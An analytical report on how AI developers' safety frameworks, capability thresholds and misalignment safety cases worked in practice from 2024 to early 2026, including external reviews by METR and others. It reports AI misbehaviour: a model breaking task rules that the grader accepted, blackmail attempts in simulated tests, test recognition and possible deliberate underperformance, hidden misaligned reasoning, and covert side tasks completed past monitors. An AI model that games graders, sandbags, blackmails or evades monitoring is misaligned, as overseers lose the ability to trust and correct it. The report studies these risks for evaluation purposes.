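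The framework lists claims that such a report could make. On misuse by malicious users, a team might argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will stop misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The claims about a misaligned model match three of Clymer and colleagues' types: the model cannot act autonomously (inability), oversight and restricted permissions would stop it (control), or it reliably follows human values and instructions (trustworthiness). OpenAI set out possible evidence for each claim, such as the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak, but did not say how much would be enough. At the Critical level, it kept a plain rule of halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

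### How much assurance is enough

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the argument | Model "sufficiently" below the threshold, or risk at "acceptable levels" | Safety case "adequate" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |

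Before any company had put these standards into practice, researchers complained that nobody knew what the standards should mean. Buhl and colleagues wrote that experts already disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques gave, expected the disagreement to grow, and called for work towards a consensus on the standard a safety case must meet. They advised decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods were more robust, but wanted developers to start writing safety cases at once.

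Two early papers used very different limits to illustrate what risk might be acceptable. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least a thousand deaths is one in ten million a year or more. Clymer and colleagues suggested a limit of 0.1 per cent for a catastrophe during the period of deployment. Over one year, that allows ten thousand times as much risk, for harms of broadly similar size. Goemans and colleagues deliberately used no number, because attaching one to test results would imply a precision that nobody had. They admitted that a qualitative standard leaves a lot of room for interpretation but thought it was more honest. That seems right given what evaluators could measure in 2024, but it left each company to decide how much risk to accept.

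The risk a company would accept could also depend on its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserved the right to lower their requirements if another developer released, or was about to develop, a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. They based this on marginal risk, the risk one developer adds to what others' models already pose. OpenAI's conditions included publicly acknowledging any such change and remaining more protective than the other developer. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its 2023 policy had called for judging models as if competitors' systems did not exist.

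The older frameworks also had vague thresholds, but they required companies to set tests and cut-offs beforehand. Under the new ones, staff would judge whether an argument was good enough once they had the results and, often, a launch date.

That made independent challenge more important, but the companies adopted only a little of it. Anthropic promised to seek outside experts' input on its assessments, but not necessarily before its final decisions. OpenAI's advisory group could ask for independent opinions, and the company's leadership could decide without the group. None of the three promised to commission a risk case. Anthropic did commit to an outside review about once a year, but the review would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. Haddon-Cave had found the same limitation in the audits of military safety cases.

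## Capability tests that stopped giving clear answers, 2025 to early 2026

In the frameworks of late 2024 and early 2025, a company's written argument usually still began with what its model could not do, but during 2025 that became hard to show. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic distinguished rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations, which are meant to show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. A rule-in evaluation has to closely resemble the real task and usually needs human volunteers.

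When a model passes a rule-out evaluation, its developer can no longer use that evaluation to show that the model is below the capability threshold, though it may still be. In 2025 the leading models began to pass these evaluations, but nobody had shown that they could do the dangerous tasks, and companies had to decide how to handle them.

### Why tests fail near a threshold

The simplest problem is that models become too capable for the tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote its Virology Capabilities Test so that the answers would be hard to find online, and expert virologists average 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic used that figure as its cut-off, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, had already exceeded it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI,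 examined the biology tests of eight AI companies. On most of the public benchmarks, models had gone from below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores. Such benchmarks, called saturated, can no longer be used to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, and high scores on questions alone were never enough to show that it had.

Even questions about practical laboratory work can be far from the real harm. The ProtocolQA benchmark asks a model to find errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct version. This weakens rule-ins most, but it also affects rule-outs, because someone has to decide what score is low enough. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent on a set of "creative biology" questions, against 14 per cent for biology PhDs who tried some of them. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card*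 (2026) for that model that it was unclear where a pass mark should be.

The way testers elicit a model's abilities can change a result more than a new model does. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to speed up a piece of machine-learning code. The company estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. With the standard software around it, Opus 4.6 reached at most 190-fold, just short of the 8-hour mark. With an experimental set-up it reached 427-fold, well past the 40-hour mark. A low score can rule out a capability only under the set-ups that testers have tried, and for this reason OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats all its capability scores as lower bounds.

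Elicitation can also inflate a score, which undermines a rule-in. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on restricted versions of the speed-up task, the testing software kept prompting the model to consider whether it could do more. The model often responded by breaking the task's rules, and the automatic grader accepted the result, so Anthropic stopped trusting those versions. Web access also inflates scores. OpenAI had reported 43 per cent for o3 on a harder version of ProtocolQA. After further work to stop the model from finding answers online, its score fell below 42 per cent, the median score for PhD scientists.

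A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous ability. The second possibility threatens rule-outs much more than rule-ins, since a model that completes a task has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Anthropic looked for this effect in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Certain kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, and the effects on other evaluations were limited. This is mildly reassuring about the capability scores, but less so about the alignment evidence. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it. The company did not think this had created a significant risk, but acknowledged that a misaligned model in that position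 could influence its own assessment.

Trials with people test more directly whether a model would help someone do harm, but few companies run them. These trials compare people who have the model with a control group who have only the internet, and the difference in their results is called uplift. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed only one such trial, by Anthropic. (Meta had run one for an earlier model, Llama 3.) Anthropic's trial used groups of eight to ten people. Groups this small can miss a real effect or show a large one by chance, so the results are weaker evidence for ruling a dangerous capability either out or in. The participants also wrote plans but did no laboratory work, so even a large, reliable effect would not show whether the plans could succeed.

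### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic met most of these problems when it assessed Claude Opus 4 against CBRN-3, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a trial, participants had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some of them with access to Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 per cent for the control group, 42 per cent for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 per cent for the group with Opus 4.

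Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio to the control group's score. It had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Sonnet 4's ratio was 1.70, which Anthropic counted as below the threshold. Opus 4's was 2.53, also under 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to the cut-off to rule out significant additional risk.

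The averages Anthropic reported, 25 ± 13 per cent for the control group and 63 ± 13 per cent for the other group, support that caution. If the ± figures are margins of error, the uncertainty in the control group's average alone allows a ratio anywhere between $63/38 \approx 1.7$ and $63/12 \approx 5.3$, a range that includes both cut-offs. If they describe the spread among participants, an average of nine people would still be uncertain by about $13/\sqrt{9} \approx 4$ points, and the ratio could be above or below 2.8.

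Ho and Berg noticed that with a control score of 25 per cent, the upper cut-off of five times that score would be 125 per cent, and they found nothing in the system card to show whether such a score was possible. They also could not find out where the two cut-offs had come from.

The other evidence was mixed. Anthropic had two long virology tasks and treated a score under 50 per cent as ruling out the dangerous capability and a score over 80 per cent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one and 72 per cent on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. But the model still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers, and every participant's plan in the trial contained critical failures.

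Anthropic released Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if later study showed it did not. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff had begun preparing the protections while the company's best model still did not need them. By May they had more than a hundred security controls, and filters that screened requests and answers using, by the company's account, a moderate amount of computing, so the protections were available when the test results became unclear. Ho and Berg thought the decision largely justified, even though they did not consider the tests strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a weapon.

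### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5, summer 2025

OpenAI reached a similar decision on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High, although it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this.

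The agent's mixed scores explain the hesitation. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's earlier models but not the median PhD scientist. On questions about practical know-how that people rarely write down, every model tested beat the 80th-percentile expert score of 63 per cent, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80 per cent. On ten very hard SecureBio questions that required searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The agent scored below o3 on two other SecureBio tests, but those scores could not be used to rule out a dangerous level of capability, because the agent had apparently changed during testing and begun to answer after a few seconds' thought.

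Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. It also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. This evidence could support either side on whether the model would help a novice, and OpenAI didn't base its decision on any single score. Its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if no single one looked important.

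This reasoning addresses a weakness in comparing each model only with the last one, because a company may never notice that it has crossed a threshold through a series of small steps. But it also makes it somewhat arbitrary which model is judged to have crossed the threshold. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the system card, noted that the agent performed similarly to o3, which OpenAI had not rated High.

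An OpenAI researcher said publicly that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it rated the reasoning version High in almost the same words it had used for the agent.

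Google DeepMind's framework already allowed for a result between yes and no, because it includes alert thresholds that models are meant to reach before they reach a Critical Capability Level. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first cyberattack level but not the level itself. It later reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer on each problem, had reached the alert threshold for helping people with weapons of mass destruction. After an alert, the company is meant to assess the model further and prepare its protections. That assessment still needs evidence, though, and Ho and Berg counted about 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's published biology evaluations as benchmarks, compared with 50 per cent at OpenAI and 40 per cent at Anthropic.

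### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, November 2025 to February 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out two thresholds for Opus 4.5: AI R&D-4, for a model that could replace a junior researcher, and CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Three months later it repeated the sentence for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
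|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (weighted score) | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Hard software problems solved, of 45 | 22.5 | 21 | 21.2 |
| Computational biology tasks past the rule-out mark, of 6 | None set for the total | 3 | 6 |
| Critical failures in a virology protocol, of 18 (fewer is more dangerous) | Below 4.5, later below 1.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The first row matters most. Anthropic had chosen 0.6 as a conservative threshold, below which it could be confident that a model could not replace a junior researcher. Opus 4.5 exceeded it by 0.004. The company had also asked 18 staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool, whether the model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic would consider this ruled out by the survey if fewer than half said yes and the median estimate of the model's effect on productivity was below threefold. None said yes, and the median estimate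 was twofold.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, arguing that the tests consisted of short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher's job involves weeks of loosely defined work with other people. That is a good reason not to treat 0.6 as proof that the model had reached the threshold, but it also means that the tests could no longer be used to settle the question. For Opus 4.6, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It described the case for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model, and put Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone".

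The biological result was nearly as hard to interpret. In a trial with Opus 4.5, PhD-level experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, would be an important warning. The uplift was 1.97 times. The assisted group averaged 0.668, which implies that the control group averaged about 0.339. If the control group had averaged below 0.334, the uplift would have exceeded 2 times.

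After consulting experts, the company lowered the critical-failure cut-off from 4.5 to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, saying the new figure better reflected the obstacles people meet when carrying out a protocol. The change made it easier for a model to be judged safe on this test, but it did not affect this result, since the average was 6.6 failures, above both cut-offs. The reasoning is sound, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. Still, setting cut-offs in advance was supposed to limit how much companies rely on their own judgment, and a company that can revise a cut-off as models approach it is relying on that judgment again.

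Anthropic responded to the AI research problem by making the threshold matter less. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Each report would meet the standard that Anthropic's policy set for models above the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the company would comply whether or not a model had crossed it. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not want compliance to depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability, and it quoted this reason again in the sabotage risk report.

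In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 but thought the system for making that decision had broken down, leaving "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions". He added that every other company's system was worse.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Each of these decisions follows the rule that protections apply unless the company can show that a model does not need them. Anthropic had adopted this default in October 2024, but it made little practical difference while this was easy to show.

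Whether the rule makes sense depends on the probability $p$ that a model is above the threshold, the expected harm $L$ that protections would prevent if it is, and the cost $C$ of the protections. Using them is worthwhile when $pL > C$, or $p > C/L$. If the protections cost a hundredth of the harm they would prevent, a company should use them as soon as $p$ passes 1 per cent. Waiting until tests confirm the capability, when $p$ might be 90 per cent, would be far too late. The precautionary decisions of 2025 look right even if the models turn out to have been harmless, because the moderate computing cost of filters is small compared with the harm of a pandemic.

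The rule also let the companies avoid an argument they could not settle, but it gives a company less reason to find out whether a model needs the protections once they are on. OpenAI carried its precautionary rating over to GPT-5, again without definitive evidence. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had met or passed the thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's ASL-3 biology tests, which made it unlikely that the company would remove the protections. But most of those were rule-out tests, so the results did not prove that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

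If the next set of protections does not exist yet, $C$ also includes the cost of holding back a model until someone builds them, perhaps for a year or more. A company would bear most of that cost itself, while most of the harm would fall on other people, so its estimate of $C/L$ is likely to be higher than the public's. The company also has a strong reason to conclude that $p$ is low, and unclear tests make that conclusion easy to reach.

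Anthropic responded differently to uncertainty about two thresholds. It acted as though the model might have crossed AI R&D-4, which was manageable because the policy required only ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written argument about misalignment. For CBRN-4 it admitted to "a substantial degree of uncertainty about the rule-out", yet kept the existing protections and released the model. A strict application of "cannot rule out" would have called for the next tier there too. The biological evidence was better than a staff survey, since it included the trial with 6.6 critical failures and the views of more than a dozen specialists. That may justify the different treatment, but an outsider cannot tell whether the burden of adding safeguards also influenced the decision. This problem is more serious at AI R&D-5, the threshold for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic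 expected to need significantly stronger safeguards at that point, including security against theft by states, but had not yet worked them out in detail.

### Could better tests have repaired the thresholds?

The same evidence could also mean that the companies had not built good enough tests. Ho and Berg make several of the arguments for this view. They argue that companies leave out details that would help readers but not attackers, such as the range of possible scores or how hard testers tried to elicit the model's abilities. They would put more trust in tests by outside bodies, which have less reason to find a model safe. They also suggest that companies could run laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months, if doing so for every model costs too much.

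Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. They found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is much better evidence about novices than any benchmark, and it suggests that the generation of models that prompted the 2025 precautions gave novices less practical help than the models' test scores implied.

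The result still does not clearly rule out uplift, because even a large effect is hard to detect when few people in either group succeed. If 5 per cent of people finish without a model and 10 per cent finish with one, a trial that divides 153 people evenly will usually miss the doubling. Ho and Berg had also warned that a trial can underestimate uplift because an attacker may have more time and determination than a volunteer, or overestimate it because volunteers get a working laboratory that an attacker would have to set up. The trial took over half a year, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, developers had already replaced the models it tested.

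Regular trials could still make benchmarks more informative. If novices got little practical help from models that scored 45 per cent on a virology benchmark, a new model with the same score would be less worrying, and testers would have some evidence for setting a cut-off. That would repair part of the threshold design for biology. It would not help with models that scored well above any the trials had covered, which are the models companies most need to assess.

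Companies could also set their tripwires earlier, at an ability well short of the dangerous one, and start building protections when a model reaches it. Google DeepMind's alerts work this way, and Anthropic's early preparation for ASL-3 shows the benefit. But a tripwire needs a reliable test as much as a threshold does. Anthropic had a tripwire for AI research, based on the two-to-eight-hour software tasks, and tested for it with the 45 hard software problems. Opus 4.6 was still just under the mark on that test when it passed the mark for AI R&D-4, the higher threshold. A company relying on the software problems alone would have had no warning. This did no harm because Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to the tripwire.

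A field trial is easier to arrange in AI research than in biology because Anthropic's own staff do AI research every day. The company had begun to study how its staff used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures support the company's conclusion better than a score of 0.612 on short exercises could, because they come from the job itself. But Anthropic called these measurements preliminary and did not give the tasks or failure rates, so readers could not check how far the model still was from the threshold.

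## The first full safety arguments about real models, 2025 to March 2026

In 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each wrote a full safety argument about the risk of misalignment in a model that people were already using. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage, using evidence about the model's abilities, its tendencies and what the company's safeguards would catch.

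### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their safety case and the tests behind it in May 2025. Eleven months later, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) analyzed it step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The case's top claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Clymer and colleagues call this an inability argument, and it did not require Google DeepMind to show that the model's goals were good.

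Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled people. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use the relevant details of its own deployment. Google DeepMind also claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities at the level needed. If both claims are true, the model cannot cause severe harm through misalignment.

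Google DeepMind based the required level of stealth on a comparison with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to succeed.

The company tested the two abilities separately and reported the results in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report. In the five stealth tests, the model has to achieve a devious aim without raising suspicion. For example, it handles customer-support tickets and can resolve more of them by cheating, as long as an overseer does not catch it. The eleven situational awareness tests mostly check whether the model identifies and changes a setting on its own system that is blocking it.

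Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests in 50 tries, and its best result on the others was 42 per cent. It did better on the stealth tests, with low success rates on three but about 44 and 35 per cent on the other two, which is similar to human performance. The margin of safety therefore came mainly from the model's weak situational awareness. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached either of its capability levels for undermining human control. It wrote "No" for both, but "Likely no" for the ability to accelerate AI research, for which it had no dedicated tests.

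Needing only one missing ability provides less of a safety margin than it seems to, because errors in the two halves of the evidence are probably not independent. If they were independent, and each half had a one in ten chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only one time in a hundred. But a model that deliberately underperformed would fail both sets of tests, and so might a model whose testers had not drawn out its full ability. Fifty failures in a row are also consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent.

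Google DeepMind named both of these problems as defeaters. It also conceded that the tests might be too hard or too specific and that it had compared the model with very few people. Other defeaters concern the comparison with employees. A model may work faster than people can check, have more opportunities to do harm, or write code that its reviewers cannot follow. A company may also have economic reasons to oversee its models less closely than it oversees its staff. Google DeepMind considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold in the near future. It extended the case only to the model's immediate successors, within four months.

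### What the outside reviewers found

Barrett and colleagues had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing. Six of them each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Under this method, a safety case should leave no credible doubt that could change its conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

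Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the case's scope and logic, looked up the literature it cited, and built their own model of the system the case was supposed to cover. They also wrote counter-cases arguing that the case did not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, following Nancy Leveson's advice on how to counter the confirmation bias of a case's authors.

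They thought the structure was clear and the tests thoughtful, praised Google DeepMind for releasing the tests, and wrote that the case was unusually open about its own possible defeaters. The company had already named ten of the twenty defeaters on their list.

But the reviewers could not tell what the case was for. The company cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that it played some part in the release. A later version of the Frontier Safety Framework described the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, which suggests that the case was research. The reviewers held it to the standard of a deployment decision. That standard is harsh for a research paper, but without knowing the case's purpose, readers can't tell how much anyone relied on it.

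The scope of the case was also unclear. Phuong and colleagues' top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, but their argument was about harm from scheming. They did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with the tools, memory and other software it would be used with. This affects the result because notes from earlier sessions or a detailed prompt could give a model the knowledge of its situation that it failed to work out in the tests.

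The reviewers' most serious objection concerns the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own billion-dollar definition, and both events were accidents, so neither shows that a saboteur would succeed. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that one change can get through ordinary controls and do severe damage without stealth. The premise needed evidence because the level of stealth in the case depends on it.

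Two of the reviewers weighed the test results by asking how much more likely the evidence $E$ would be if a claim $C$ were true than if it were false, which is the ratio $P(E \mid C)/P(E \mid \neg C)$. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the things tested. They only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use, since a model might also fail because the tests were narrow or because it was bad at using tools. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. This weakens the situational awareness side of the case, where the margin had looked widest.

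Barrett and colleagues wrote that these gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to Google DeepMind. They published in April 2026, long after the end of the four months for which the company had vouched for the case.

### Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic wrote its report as practice for the affirmative case that its policy would require once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Opus 4 had not crossed it, so its release did not depend on the result. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025).

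Anthropic called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that the company had achieved some predetermined level of risk, and it wanted only to describe the risk at the time. This was more honest than claiming to meet a standard that did not exist, but it also meant that the report set no limit the model could have exceeded.

In the report, Anthropic (2025) covered only sabotage risk and left out harm that people intend, such as using the model to make a weapon. The argument has three main claims:

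1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may still misbehave in rare, isolated situations.

Most of the evidence for the third claim came from an alignment audit, in which staff used well over a dozen kinds of test and spent hundreds of hours interacting with the model. In extreme simulated situations, Opus 4 sometimes did alarming things such as attempting blackmail, but it nearly always described its actions openly. The auditors found no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

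An audit like this is strong evidence only if the model cannot deceive the auditors. Anthropic used the first two claims to argue that it could not, because a model that makes frequent mistakes and cannot hide what it has done would probably be caught in at least one of hundreds of test scenarios. The model's weak ability therefore made some kinds of sabotage unlikely to succeed and also made the evidence about its goals more believable. The argument loses both of these supports if the model's ability improves.

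Anthropic then applied the claims to nine pathways by which sabotage could help bring about a catastrophe. For each pathway, it estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be. For example, a model could try to slow down safety research by doing slightly poor work everywhere. Each act would be easy, and monitoring would miss many of them, but the model would need a persistent goal to do this constantly, and the audit should have found that goal. If the plan depended on a few difficult actions, the model's unreliability and the company's monitoring would offer more protection.

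Both arguments are weak against rare, simple acts. Anthropic's example was a model that leaks the company's confidential information. Anthropic was less able to rule out this pathway than any other, but also considered it the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

Anthropic rated each protection as weak, moderate or strong and concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It did not give a probability, because its staff could not agree on one. The conclusion also covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

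### The reviews of the pilot

METR and Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report with access to the passages that Anthropic removed before publication. According to Anthropic, both agreed with its assessment of the risk but had doubts about parts of the evidence and reasoning. Anthropic accepted most of the criticisms.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes METR's access in detail. Anthropic gave METR the draft internal review, samples of data from the alignment assessment, and the internal evidence behind the finding that Opus 4 was below the autonomy threshold. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. It asked to interview staff who had not seen the company's answers, but spoke to only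 one before publishing. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had gone into each model.

METR agreed that the risk was very low and that each of the nine pathways contributed little. It fully agreed with the claim about complex tasks and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations in the report would not reveal.

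Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that keeping quiet about a misaligned goal, or recognising a test and behaving well in it, may be simple. Training could make either behaviour a habit that requires no written reasoning, so anyone reading the model's reasoning would find nothing wrong. If so, the audit could miss a dangerous goal even if Anthropic was right about complex tasks, and the evidence that the model had no such goals would be weaker than Anthropic thought.

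Anthropic had some evidence against this concern. In about 5 per cent of the audit conversations, its staff saw clear written signs that Opus 4 knew it was being tested, and the model's behaviour changed little in those cases. But METR was worried about cases where the model suspected a test and didn't write it down, which this evidence doesn't cover. METR still thought the danger unlikely, because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. In the later stages of the review, Anthropic saw warning signs in how Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 behaved when they recognised tests.

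Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Miscommunication within the company had caused the error, which affected evidence that several parts of the argument relied on. Anthropic revised those parts and said that METR's questions had sped up changes to how it trained newer models.

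An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic changed the report in response. Two of the remaining significant issues concern the disagreement about hidden reasoning and tests. The third is that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some pathways. METR also checked the passages Anthropic had removed and found the removals reasonable. Anthropic read METR's review before publication, under a confidentiality agreement, and did not change it.

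### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on its model's weaknesses in its safety argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that is highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. This time the company began with the model's goals. It argued that its current training methods were relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals, that an alignment assessment had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It also argued that the model could not do enough long-term planning or hidden reasoning to get an ambitious plan past the company's safeguards.

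This was a step in the shift that Clymer and colleagues had predicted, from safety arguments based on inability towards ones based on trustworthiness, although limited ability still supported the last two claims.

One test of that ability has the model carry out a suspicious side task while appearing to work only on its main task. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, more often than recent models had. Anthropic concluded that a model this skilled, if it had a hidden goal, would almost certainly get caught. This is convincing for a plan with many steps, since a model with an 18 per cent chance at each of five steps would complete them all about once in 5,000 attempts. It is much less convincing for a single act, which would succeed nearly one time in five. Anthropic did not consider the test strong evidence and had no human scores to compare the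 result with. It placed no confidence in a second test, because that test had clearly failed to draw out the model's full ability.

The company said its biggest challenge in assessing alignment was that models recognise tests. To make its scenarios more realistic, it based some of them on how its staff used the model. It also studied the model's behaviour in pilot use.

The verdict was again "very low but not negligible". Anthropic said this described both the marginal risk and the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. But the new report left out the pathway about leaks, and in five of the eight remaining pathways, a protection behind the verdict had become weaker or no longer appeared.

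| Pathway | Protection | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread poor work on safety research | Limited dependence on AI | Moderate | Weak |
| Model copies itself to outside servers | Monitoring | Strong | Moderate |
| Unauthorised copy runs inside Anthropic | Limited ability | Moderate or strong | Not listed |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Limits on use | Moderate or strong | Weak |
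| Influence on government decisions | Monitoring | Moderate | Weak |

The risk may still have been very low, since lower ratings on some protections do not show how much the total risk rose. But a reader who compared only the two verdicts would not know that anything had changed.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that readers use its review of the first. It again agreed with the verdict, but with more reservations. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and it suspected that the model's awareness of tests had made the alignment assessment less sensitive. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it thought there might be more. After Anthropic revised the report, METR repeated its warning about weak supporting claims in its review of the March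 version.

METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### Compared with a threshold test

A capability test could not have found the mistake about training that METR's questions uncovered, since it had no effect on how well Opus 4 did on a task. The mistake mattered because Anthropic had written down a claim about the model's reasoning, and an outsider could ask what the claim depended on.

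Written arguments also let a company use evidence that capability thresholds don't take into account. Opus 4.6 was in what Anthropic called a "gray zone" on AI research ability, and more capability tests would not have shown what the model would do with that ability. In the risk report, Anthropic could address that question directly, using evidence about the model's goals and the company's safeguards.

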